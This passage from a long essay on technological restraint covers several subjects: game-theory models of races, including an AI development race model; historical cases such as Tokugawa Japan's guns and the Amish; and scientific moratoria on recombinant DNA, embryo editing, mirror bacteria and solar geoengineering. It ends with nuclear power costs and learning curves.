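The left side is the expected loss from keeping an agreement that the rival breaks. The right side is the expected benefit of avoiding a harm to oneself that no one else would have caused. With *D* at 6, the condition is 4*q* < 2(1 − *q*), so halting is the better choice if *q* is below one third.

In general, *q* must be below (*D* − *B*)/(*D* − *B* + *L*). If new evidence doubled the harm to 12, a state could tolerate up to a two-in-three chance that its rival was cheating. If an ally promised help that cut *L* from 4 to 2, the threshold would rise from one third to one half. Better inspection lowers *q*. But in the prisoner's dilemma, where *D* is smaller than *B*, even perfect inspection is not enough. The parties would also need to penalize continuing or share the benefits, so that being alone ahead was worth less.

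### Where the model is too simple

Real contests often have more than two players, which makes a halt harder. Suppose a state has five rivals, each equally likely to cheat and deciding independently, and one cheater does as much damage as five. The chance that none of them cheats must then exceed two thirds, so each rival must be less than about 8 percent likely to cheat.

The states may also disagree about the danger. If one believes that *D* is 6 and the other believes it is 3, the second will continue whatever the first does. The first can predict this, so it continues too. An agreement therefore depends on persuading the least worried of the states that matter, however frightened the others are.

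A state also contains groups with different interests. A company or a branch of the armed forces may collect most of *B* while the public bears most of *D*, and a government that listens mainly to such groups will behave as if the harm were small. Rulers may also hold back a technology that would strengthen the country but weaken their own position.

Two other simplifications make the model too pessimistic. First, it assumes that a second programme adds nothing to the harm. If a second programme makes an accident so much more likely that the extra harm is greater than *L*, a state might halt alone for its own safety. Second, the model has only one round. States that deal with each other for decades can restart their own work when they catch a cheat, so the honest party loses only the head start that the cheat has gained. This can make a halt worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma, unless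 the first to succeed gains an advantage that nobody can later reverse.

### A race in which nobody halts

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. None of the teams considers stopping, and each decides only how careful to be. The researchers designed the model for AI but thought it could apply to any race with a large prize for finishing first.

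Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

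In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to a rival. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the cut only makes a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses *s* = μ/*en*, or full safety if that is above 1. More teams mean less safety, because each team is less likely to win and so less likely to cause a disaster by cutting safety.

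Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Setting μ to 2 in their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
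| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Halving the enmity lowers the risk in every row where it was above zero. Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities increases the risk. A team that discovers it is weak has to gamble to have a chance of winning, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. There are exceptions. If skill counts for little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. If skill counts for a great deal and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

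The percentages depend on assumptions chosen to make the algebra manageable, so only the direction of these effects deserves much confidence. Even so, they complicate arms control inspections. Halting is easier when each side can check whether its rival has stopped, but an inspector who visits a laboratory may also learn how close the rival is to success, which can make a race more reckless. Armstrong and colleagues also note that teams which keep their progress secret find it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement.

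### Competition and technological determinism

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe appealed to competition to defend a moderate form of technological determinism, the view that Brown and Duguid had blamed for Joy's pessimism. He suggested that determinists and their critics could both be right, at different scales. Engineers, customers and officials have real choices about a particular product in a particular decade, but there is much less room for choice over centuries and across many societies.

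Dafoe called his mechanism "military–economic adaptationism". Societies compete for wealth and military power, and those with more effective technologies tend to conquer their neighbours, outgrow them or get copied by them, whether or not anyone wants the overall result. Kaczynski made a similar argument, but in Dafoe's theory the pressure is only as strong as the competition, and it applies only to technologies that add to a society's power. A society that is remote, dominant or protected by someone else should be freer to refuse such technologies.

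Some statistical evidence supports this. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that leaders speed up the adoption of technology because they fear attack or coercion by other countries. They found that, over about 200 years, countries adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. Much else changed over that period, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference rivalry caused. Cases of restraint offer another test. If Dafoe is right, they should occur where outside rivalry is weak and end when it grows.

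### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

The best-known case is Japan's return from guns to swords, which Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, described in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). *A Giant Step Back* (Watt, 1979), a review of the book, retells the story. Portuguese sailors brought two matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, during a civil war. Japanese smiths copied them, and by 1575 one army could field 10,000 gunners. Perrin thought that Japan by then had more and better guns than any European country. But the samurai had spent years mastering the sword, and they hated a weapon that a peasant could use to kill them after a little training. From 1603 the Tokugawa shoguns took control of gunmaking and allowed very little production, and the country went back to swords, spears and bows.

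Perrin concluded that Japan "chose to do this, and it succeeded", as quoted by lupusyonderboy in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 1)*. According to Chinese Martial Studies' *Forgetting about the Gun* (2020), he was really thinking about nuclear disarmament. Even then, Watt doubted that the example of a closed feudal society during a long peace could prove that people can control technology.

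Historians of Japan have rejected much of this story. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) collects their findings. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors had only 200. A lord in Kumamoto counted 1,630 guns in village hands in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. The historian David Howell found that villagers regarded guns as farm tools, which they used to scare or kill animals that ate their crops. Warriors also kept their guns. *Displaying Authority* (Lauro, 2012) describes shoguns and lords who filled their arsenals with guns and carried them at hunts, weddings and funerals.

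Gunmaking did decline, as did the improvement of guns. From 1607 the shogunate required gunsmiths at Nagahama, one of the main centres, to get its approval for sales. But production at Sakai, another centre, did not peak until 1653, at 3,883 guns, so the early controls cannot have had the immediate effect that Perrin described. By around 1700 Sakai was making 500 at most. Flintlocks, which fire without a burning cord, had reached Japan by 1643, but Galindo García (2026) found in *Tools and regalia* that they remained diplomatic gifts and objects of study.

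lupusyonderboy's *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* reports the historian Conrad Totman's explanation that guns went out of fashion because the wars had stopped. After the Shimabara uprising of 1637–38, Japan had no serious war for more than two centuries. In the model, *L* was close to zero, since no foreign enemy could exploit the shogun's old-fashioned guns. Japan is therefore weak evidence for restraint, since the shoguns gave up something they hardly needed.

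The shogunate had to enforce this peace, though. More than 200 lords had their own warriors, some had fought against the Tokugawa, and they could easily have raced to rearm against one another. The shogunate made them spend alternate years in Edo, its capital, and leave their wives and heirs there. Guards on the main roads searched for guns being carried into the city. A lord who stopped arming could therefore be fairly confident that his neighbour had stopped too, whereas two sovereign states have no higher authority to give them that confidence.

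Enomoto describes a better example of restraint, between lords and villagers, who both had plenty of guns. Villagers who rose up against their lord brought guns to signal to one another and did not fire at people, and lords did not fire at them either. The shogunate generally forbade lords to shoot unless the villagers had used guns as weapons first, and a lord who shot his own peasants risked losing his authority over them. This is very close to an assurance game, with each side prepared to hold back as long as the other did. Howell dates the end of the arrangement to the 1840s, when villagers started to treat their guns as weapons because they feared outlaws and masterless samurai.

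Foreign rivalry ended Japan's neglect of military technology. Britain's defeat of China in 1842 alarmed Japanese officials, and in 1853 an American squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry sailed into Edo Bay to demand that Japan open its ports. The shogunate was too weak to rearm the country by itself and had to let the lords do it. A photograph from the 1860s, reproduced in Chinese Martial Studies, shows a samurai with the same type of musket that the British army used until 1867. The shoguns had feared that better guns would threaten their rule, and in 1868 two of the newly armed domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, led the overthrow of the shogunate.

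### The end of the Ming voyages

Between 1405 and 1433, China's Ming emperors sent seven fleets across the Indian Ocean under Admiral Zheng He. The first carried about 27,000 men, and later ones reached East Africa. Then the emperors stopped sending them, and the state never built ships on that scale again.

China stopped Zheng He's voyages because they cost a great deal and earned little, not because the ships were dangerous. Civil officials also disliked the influence that the voyages gave to palace eunuchs such as Zheng He. After the state reopened the Grand Canal in 1415, it needed fewer seagoing ships because barges could carry grain to the north.

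The decision carried little risk at sea, where no foreign navy threatened China. On land, however, rivalry was fierce. The Mongols captured the emperor in 1449, and the government needed its money for the northern frontier. Competition can make a state drop one technology to pay for another. This is compatible with Dafoe's theory, but it means that a state under pressure will not necessarily pursue everything it can build.

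The retreat was also less complete than people often suppose. The Ming had restricted private overseas trade since 1371, mainly to control smuggling and piracy, but merchants kept building ocean-going ships illegally, and the government legalised much of their trade in 1567. When Portuguese ships caused trouble on the coast in 1521 and 1522, the Ming defeated them at sea and then copied their cannon. China did not suffer a disastrous defeat at sea until the war with Britain of 1839–42. That was four centuries after the last voyage, and so much had happened in between that the defeat is hard to blame on the decision to stop.

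### Cardwell's law

One court could end the voyages for all of China. Columbus found backing because he could apply to more than one European court. Portugal turned him down, and the Spanish monarchs refused him before changing their minds. The geographer Jared Diamond uses this contrast to argue that Europe's political divisions kept any single ruler from blocking a technology.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr had made a more general argument in the 1990s. He started from an observation by Donald Cardwell, a historian of technology, that no nation has been very creative for more than a short period of its history. Mokyr called this Cardwell's law and explained it by politics. Every successful technology leaves some people with skills and money tied to it. They have good reason to resist whatever comes next, and they can use guilds, regulations and laws to do so. On this view, a society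 left to itself tends to slow its own technological progress, the opposite of what Kaczynski expected.

Rivalry between states prevents a technology from being halted everywhere. In 1685 the Holy Roman Emperor banned the ribbon loom, which let one worker weave many ribbons at once. Manufacturers in Basel, Switzerland, used it anyway and built a large export trade. German guilds had probably delayed the loom in their own towns, but their customers could buy Swiss ribbons.

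Cardwell's law is a loose generalisation from a handful of countries, and "very creative" is hard to measure. But the ribbon loom illustrates a real limit on what one government can do. A government can protect its own weavers for a time, but this costs more as its neighbours' machines improve.

### Rulers who block innovation

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson asked in 2006 why rulers would block a technology that would make their countries richer, when they could tax the new wealth. They answered that economic change can also weaken a ruler's hold on power and help rivals take over. They argued that rulers who face strong political competition seldom block innovation, because they are likely to be replaced if they fall behind, and that firmly entrenched rulers seldom block it because they have little to fear from it. In their account, the rulers most likely to block innovation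 are fairly secure but could still lose their position, especially if they have a lot to lose by leaving power.

The payoff model needs a small change to cover this. Suppose that a technology does no general harm, that a rival state already has it, and that adopting it would reduce the ruler's power, a loss of *P*. Refusing it would mean a loss of *L*, so the ruler will refuse if *P* is larger than *L*. The ruler can avoid *P* by refusing, whereas the harm *D* occurs if anyone continues. A ruler may therefore hold back for a long time, whatever other countries do.

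Acemoglu and Robinson's main examples are early nineteenth-century Austria and Russia, whose governments were slow to allow factories and railways because they feared revolution. Russia's delay ended with the Crimean War of 1853–56. No railway reached the Crimea, so Russian soldiers and supplies had to travel there by road, while Britain and France brought theirs by steamship. After the defeat, Tsar Alexander II freed the serfs and encouraged railway building. The government had learned from losing the war that *L* was much larger than it had thought.

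The same reasoning fits the shoguns, who cared more about rebellious lords than about foreign armies until 1853. Such cases are limited as evidence because these rulers held back to protect themselves, and they could do so alone as long as no powerful neighbour took advantage. A state that fears a shared danger gains nothing from halting while its rival continues, so it has to get the rival to stop too, as governments have sometimes done by treaty.

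### The Amish

The Amish have no ruler to protect, and they live among competitors who use nearly everything they refuse. They are a Christian community of about 400,000 people in North America, divided into church districts of perhaps 20 to 40 families. Each district has its own rules, the Ordnung, which members reaffirm twice a year before communion.

The Amish judge a technology mainly by what it would do to the community. Most districts forbid members to own a car, because cars would let families live and work far apart, but allow them to ride in one that somebody else drives. Many keep telephones out of the house and put one in a shared hut nearby. An Amish carpenter may refuse electricity from the public grid and run his tools on compressed air from a diesel engine. Members sometimes try out a device before the district decides on it, and may have to give it up if the leaders dislike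 the results. The Amish have kept several technologies optional for about a century, although Kaczynski thought that an optional technology would eventually become compulsory.

The Amish population has been doubling roughly every 20 years, because the Amish have large families and most of their children choose to join the church. This contradicts Kaczynski's theory of selection, by which they should be losing. They can hold back because *L* is small for them. A better-equipped neighbour may grow cheaper maize, but the police and courts would stop him from seizing an Amish farm. The Amish refuse military service, and the United States defends them with weapons they would not use themselves. It also accommodates their way of life in law. In 1972 the Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade.

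A whole country could not easily copy this arrangement, because it would need a stronger country to protect it and keep making the diesel engines and medicines. The Amish also do not stop anyone else from developing the technologies they reject.

Commercial pressure has changed some Amish rules. In the late 1960s, dairies told farmers in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, that they would no longer collect milk in cans. Amish leaders there accepted refrigerated tanks powered by diesel engines, but insisted that the dairies not collect on Sundays. Rising land prices have since pushed many Amish men out of farming and into building and small businesses, where customers expect to reach them by phone. Some districts now disagree about whether these men may carry mobile phones.

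## When scientists stop their own research

Scientists need colleagues to fund, publish and cite their work, so a field that disapproves of an experiment can damage the career of anyone who runs it. An Amish farmer who buys a car similarly risks his place in the church. Bill Joy was relying on this kind of peer pressure when he asked scientists to refuse dangerous research.

A self-imposed stop usually starts with a few leading researchers, who often notice the danger because they are planning the experiment themselves. They publish a call asking others to put off specific work. Nobody has to obey it, so a lot depends on whether funding agencies refuse grants and journals turn down papers. A meeting sets the conditions for starting again, and the stop ends if researchers can meet them. If they can't, or if nobody agrees on what would be enough, the stop may become a taboo that keeps young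 scientists away from the subject.

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing their results on nuclear fission because he feared Germany would use them. The attempt failed when Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway and others soon followed. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, scientists did not try such self-policing again until 1974.

### Recombinant DNA

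Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists were alarmed, and he postponed the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a much simpler way to copy foreign genes in bacteria, and several groups began planning to use it.

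At the request of the US National Academy of Sciences, Berg gathered a small committee, which published a letter in *Science* in July 1974. The letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The letter asked only for care in a broader class of experiments with animal DNA.

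The eleven signers included Cohen and Boyer, so the people best placed to do the work were among those giving it up. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of such research, to set up a committee to write guidelines. They also called for an international meeting early the next year, so their colleagues could see roughly when the stop would end.

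Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. This is plausible for university biologists, who had little to gain by cheating because they earn credit by publishing, and a paper would have exposed them. A government that wants a weapon does not need to publish. The Soviet Union was setting up a secret biological weapons organisation, Biopreparat, at about this time, and its scientists later bred dangerous bacteria that resisted antibiotics.

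The international meeting was held in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. It changed the question from whether to do the experiments to how to do them safely. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that the participants agreed most of the work should go ahead, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. The statement described four levels of containment. The lowest required little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench, while the highest required air locks, showers on the way out and the treatment of all waste.

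They also proposed a newer kind of barrier, weakening the bacteria so much that they could not survive outside the laboratory. Berg and colleagues expected this to make the experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. A few experiments stayed off limits, including copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product. The rules were to be strictest at first and change as people learned more.

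The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, drawing heavily on Asilomar. They applied to researchers funded by the NIH, though most companies followed them too. In 1977 it emerged that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, had used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified, and the team had to start again with an approved one. By then, experience suggested that the early fears were exaggerated. The NIH started relaxing the rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions.

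The full stop had lasted about seven months. Boyer helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, two months before the guidelines appeared, and in 1978 its scientists and their partners made human insulin in bacteria. The episode is good evidence that a small profession can pause research it expects to resume, but poor evidence that a technology can be relinquished, because the biologists never tried to give theirs up. Open letters calling on AI developers to pause since 2023 have taken a similar form but requested much more.

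### Editing human embryos

Heritable, or germline, editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so the resulting person can pass the changes on to their children, whereas editing adult cells affects only the patient. CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, made gene editing much easier from 2012. In April 2015 a Chinese team reported using it on non-viable human embryos, and that December national academies from the United States, Britain and China held a summit on human gene editing in Washington.

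The summit's organisers said it would be "irresponsible" to use germline editing in patients until researchers had settled the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" in favour of the particular use. They did not restrict laboratory research. They set no date and named nobody to decide when the conditions had been met, so this halt was much vaguer than the one in 1974.

He Jiankui, a researcher at a university in Shenzhen, ignored it. In November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, the organisers learned that he had edited the embryos of twin girls born the month before. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but the medical case for the edit was weak because clinics can already keep a man from passing on the virus by washing his sperm. Several American scientists had known or suspected what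 he was planning. Some advised against it, but none made it public.

David Baltimore, who had signed the Berg letter, chaired the Hong Kong summit. After He Jiankui's talk he told the audience that there had been "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". Baltimore and the biologist Robin Lovell-Badge describe the scene in a chapter of *Realizing the Promise and Minimizing the Perils of AI for Science*, a collection edited by Jamieson, Kearney and Mazza (2025).

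The profession's penalties came after the children had been born. His university dismissed He Jiankui, and no major journal published his account of the experiment. The state punished him more severely, with a three-year prison sentence in December 2019 for practising medicine illegally, and China later tightened its law. He has since been released and has returned to gene editing without government support, according to *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025), a summary of a talk by the Stanford law professor Hank Greely.

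The summit that condemned the experiment also said it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" to clinical trials. Others disagreed. In 2019 a group of scientists that included Berg called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on pregnancies with edited embryos, under which countries would agree not to allow them unless certain conditions were met. The head of the NIH supported the idea, but BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* reported that stem cell scientists were divided. A third summit in 2023 again found heritable editing "unacceptable at this time".

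Baltimore and Lovell-Badge knew of no further attempts when they wrote, but said they were "reluctant to credit the summit statements for this restraint". That caution seems right, because many countries ban the procedure and anyone tempted to repeat it knew what had happened to He Jiankui. Few couples need it, since most people who carry a serious inherited disease can have a healthy child by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors test the embryos and choose an unaffected one.

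In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on embryo editing. Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) proposes enforcing it through stronger laws, no academic or financial rewards for researchers who go ahead without approval, and limits on access to the equipment and materials. The organisations' members include many companies that edit genes in patients' non-reproductive cells. These companies have little use for embryo editing, and another scandal could damage public trust in the treatments they sell.

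The call came as investors were taking an interest. Fortune (2025) reported that a startup called Preventive had raised $30 million, with backing from Brian Armstrong, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Oliver Mulherin, the husband of OpenAI's Sam Altman. Cathy Tie, who co-founded another startup, Manhattan Genomics, planned to start with monkeys. The three organisations repeated their position that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), where they complained of commercial efforts to "normalize" the practice.

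Manhattan Genomics and a third startup, Bootstrap Bio, shut down within about a year of launching, citing money problems and internal conflict, according to a news report that the Center for Genetics and Society republished. But Tie now runs a new company, Origin Genomics. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) says the company aims to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Preventive was still active in May 2026, when Piquard (2026) profiled it and Origin Genomics in *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies*.

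Congress forbids the Food and Drug Administration to accept applications for trials with edited embryos, so nobody can lawfully start a pregnancy with one in the United States. But American law does not prohibit private research that stops short of pregnancy, according to a report reprinted in Jewish World Review. The main obstacle to that research is technical. In June 2026 ISCT drew attention to a report that base editing, a more precise relative of CRISPR, had corrected some mutations in human embryos and created others.

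If a company solves that problem, the moratorium will lose much of its justification. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, also cite the lack of medical need and unresolved ethical questions, including the danger of a new eugenics. Those reasons would still apply if the technology improved, but scientists agree most easily that it is not safe yet.

### Mirror bacteria

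Many of the molecules of life can exist in a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, but living things almost always use only one. Natural proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and the sugars in DNA are right-handed, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). A mirror bacterium would have all its molecules reversed. Nobody has made one, but chemists have made mirror versions of individual proteins, which are interesting as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

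In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make a whole mirror bacterium. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect it. The viruses and small predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. It could use fewer nutrients, but the lack of enemies might more than make up for this. The scientists said they could not rule out "pervasive lethal infections" in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans (quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*).

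Some of the authors had worked towards mirror life themselves. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had a US government grant to explore how to build a mirror cell, but gave up the project. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the authors believe nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

This stop came at a much earlier stage than the others. In early 2025 the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* cited scientists who thought the technology was still more than ten years away and would be expensive to develop. Nobody's company or career depended on finishing it. Researchers can also keep most of the likely benefits, because they can make mirror proteins chemically, without a living mirror cell.

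Other bodies responded quickly. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and two American philanthropies, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not fund attempts to make mirror organisms, as ECOticias reported. In 2026 the US government barred federal money for mirror-life research as part of a wider policy on dangerous biology. But no government had passed a law against such research by September, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy, and scientists disagreed about a ban.

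Much of the disagreement is over which research to forbid. A mirror protein is harmless and possibly useful, while a mirror bacterium might be a catastrophe, but the steps between them include making mirror enzymes and eventually a mirror ribosome, which cells use to build proteins. In 2022 a Chinese team led by Ting Zhu made a mirror version of an enzyme that copies DNA into RNA. The UN's scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life "is growing", BBC Science Focus reported. If scientists forbid only the last step, someone who ignores them may have little left to do, but forbidding the early steps means giving up research with real medical uses, and fewer scientists will agree to that.

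The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests starting with a code of conduct and voluntary pledges from scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for government action. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, want governments to begin work on laws and treaties at the same time, because those take so long. Starting both at once is better if the technology really is about ten years off. Scientists have given up very little so far by stopping voluntarily, so their restraint is weak evidence of what will happen when they are close to being able to make a mirror cell.

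### Solar geoengineering

No letter or meeting started the taboo on solar geoengineering research. Climate scientists worried that if people believed there was a cheap way to cool the planet, governments would stop trying to cut emissions. Before 2006, only one or two papers on the subject appeared each year, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023).

Paul Crutzen changed this in 2006, when he argued in *Climatic Change* that researchers should look seriously at putting sulphur into the stratosphere. He had shared a Nobel Prize for his work on the ozone layer and was an editor of the journal. By 2009 more than 50 papers on the subject were appearing each year. Rising alarm about the climate probably accounts for part of the increase. But Crutzen's standing also mattered, because a norm that works through reputation has little effect on someone whose reputation is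 already secure. A junior scientist who had written the same essay would have had trouble publishing it and might have regretted trying.

Four years later, about 170 scientists and other experts met at Asilomar to discuss rules for geoengineering research. The organisers chose the site as a reminder of the 1975 meeting. The participants called for more research under public oversight. The meeting had much less effect than the first one, partly because no agency was ready to turn its recommendations into conditions for grants.

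Outdoor experiments remained very hard. AI Impacts counts two attempts to test injecting particles into the stratosphere between 2010 and 2023, and neither test took place. The better known is SCoPEx, a Harvard project that would have released up to two kilograms of material from a balloon about 20 kilometres up, to see how the particles behaved. A first flight, planned for northern Sweden in 2021, would have tested only the equipment. The Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Sámi people, objected along with Swedish environmental groups, and Harvard's own advisory committee recommended a delay. The flight never happened, and Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

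Two kilograms of chalk dust would have done no measurable harm. The opponents objected to where the research might lead, and they won with few people and little money. AI Impacts treats such campaigns as one of two main causes of the lack of outdoor geoengineering tests. The other is that most climate scientists oppose geoengineering. These scientists write the international climate reports that guide government funders, so the research rarely gets government money.

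Their influence has since weakened. In 2025 a British government agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including some small outdoor experiments. Private ventures don't need climate scientists' approval. Make Sunsets, a tiny American company, has released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide since 2022 and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. The amounts are far too small to affect the climate, but Mexico responded to an early launch on its territory by announcing a ban. Stardust, a company with offices in Israel and the United States, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop its own particles, which it hopes to sell to governments.

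Some American states have gone further than the scientists. Tennessee outlawed geoengineering in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Much of the support for these laws rested on the false belief that aircraft are already spraying the population with chemicals. The laws may outlast the professional taboo, but they do little to stop a company that can launch from another state or country.

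### What made the stops hold

The table compares the four cases on the points that seem to have mattered most.

| Case | Stage when the stop came | Who could do the work | How attractive it was | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Already working in a few laboratories | Most good molecular biology laboratories | Very, with no substitute | Ended in 1975 with safety rules |
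| Embryo editing | Possible in embryos, but unsafe | Many laboratories with help from an IVF clinic | Slightly for most patients, more for investors | Broken in 2018, otherwise holding |
| Mirror bacteria | At least ten years from success | A few well-funded groups | Slightly, since mirror proteins don't need a mirror cell | No known attempts |
| Solar geoengineering | Mostly theory | Large countries, though anyone can release a little | Very for the world, slightly for any one researcher | Papers common, outdoor tests starting |

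An early stop is easier to keep because fewer people have invested in the work, but harder to justify because there is less evidence of danger. Later evidence can also be reassuring, as the biologists of 1974 found. The attraction of the work seems to matter more than timing. Scientists gave up whole lines of research when they could get most of the benefit another way. They had no substitute for recombinant DNA and did not give it up, and Berg's committee probably could not have persuaded them to.

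The size of the community matters mainly because cheating is easier to notice in a small one. In 1974 the committee knew most of the leading laboratories, and the moratorium covered a few well-defined experiments. By 2018 CRISPR was so widespread that nobody could have kept track of everyone using it. Yet some people knew about He Jiankui's plans, so a better channel for reporting them might have prevented the births. The Hong Kong statement called for enforceable standards of professional behaviour, but science has no equivalent of the medical boards that can revoke a doctor's licence.

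Professional penalties are also weak because science gives most of its rewards to whoever is first. Robert Edwards faced fierce criticism for his work on IVF in the 1970s and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2010. A scientist who breaks a taboo may reasonably hope for the same if the children turn out healthy. Losing grants is even less of a threat to a company with $30 million. But such a company still needs embryologists, clinics, suppliers and a country that will let it operate, which is presumably why the call for a ten-year moratorium includes laws and limits on supplies as well as disapproval.

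### Leaving the public out

Lawyers and journalists attended Asilomar, but almost all the people making the decisions were life scientists, so scientists who wanted to do the research were deciding how much risk their neighbours should accept. The organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda, which helped the participants reach agreement in a few days.

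Those neighbours soon objected. On the evening in June 1976 when the NIH guidelines came out, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, opened a public hearing on recombinant DNA. "No one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake," he said. The city then set up a citizens' review board, under threat of a complete ban if it could not agree on rules. The board met in public twice a week that autumn, and scientists explained their experiments to people outside the field.

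In February 1977 the city council unanimously adopted rules stricter than the NIH's, including regular laboratory inspections and a new local committee on biological hazards. In the collection edited by Jamieson and colleagues, the historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser argue that the process built public trust, and they note that Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted the industry anyway, but the review did not drive it away, as many scientists had feared it would.

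Cambridge had an advantage over the other cases because the people at risk from a leak lived in one city and could elect a council. Nobody represents everyone geoengineering would affect, or the descendants of a child with edited genes. The Sámi had every right to object to a balloon over their land, but farmers in hotter countries, who might gain most from geoengineering, had no say in whether the balloon flew. Patients with inherited diseases could also object that they had no say in the moratorium on embryo editing, although the conference behind the 2025 call included some patients and religious leaders.

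The organisers of the 2015 summit tried to meet the objection by requiring a broad societal consensus, but they did not say how to tell when one existed. Opponents of embryo editing can always point to people who still disagree, and a company with a waiting list of parents can argue that its customers already accept it.

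## National bans, funding limits and regulation

Scientists can shame a company that edits embryos, but they can't close it down as a government can. A government can make the work a crime, stop funding it, or impose rules that make it too expensive to be worth doing. But its authority ends at the border, which researchers and customers can often cross.

### Nuclear power and the learning curve

In the 1960s American companies could build a nuclear plant in 40 to 60 months. In 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal court ruled that the government had to examine each plant's environmental effects before licensing it. Safety rules multiplied during the 1970s, and more followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. By the late 1970s plants of the same types routinely took 150 to 200 months, according to Pielke's *Can America Build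 Nuclear Again?*, and construction costs eventually rose from roughly $1,000 to nearly $11,000 per kilowatt of capacity. The United States never banned nuclear power, but after Three Mile Island no company began building a new plant in the country until 2013.

Most products get cheaper as people make more of them. Economists describe this with a learning curve, in which the cost falls by a fixed share each time total output to date doubles. If the first unit costs *C*₁, the cost when total output reaches *x* units is

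*C*(*x*) = *C*₁ × *x*^(−*b*)

where *b* is larger for industries that learn faster. Doubling *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*), so the saving per doubling, called the learning rate, is 1 − 2^(−*b*). The table shows what remains of the first unit's cost at two learning rates. An international guideline for advanced reactors recommends assuming the lower one.

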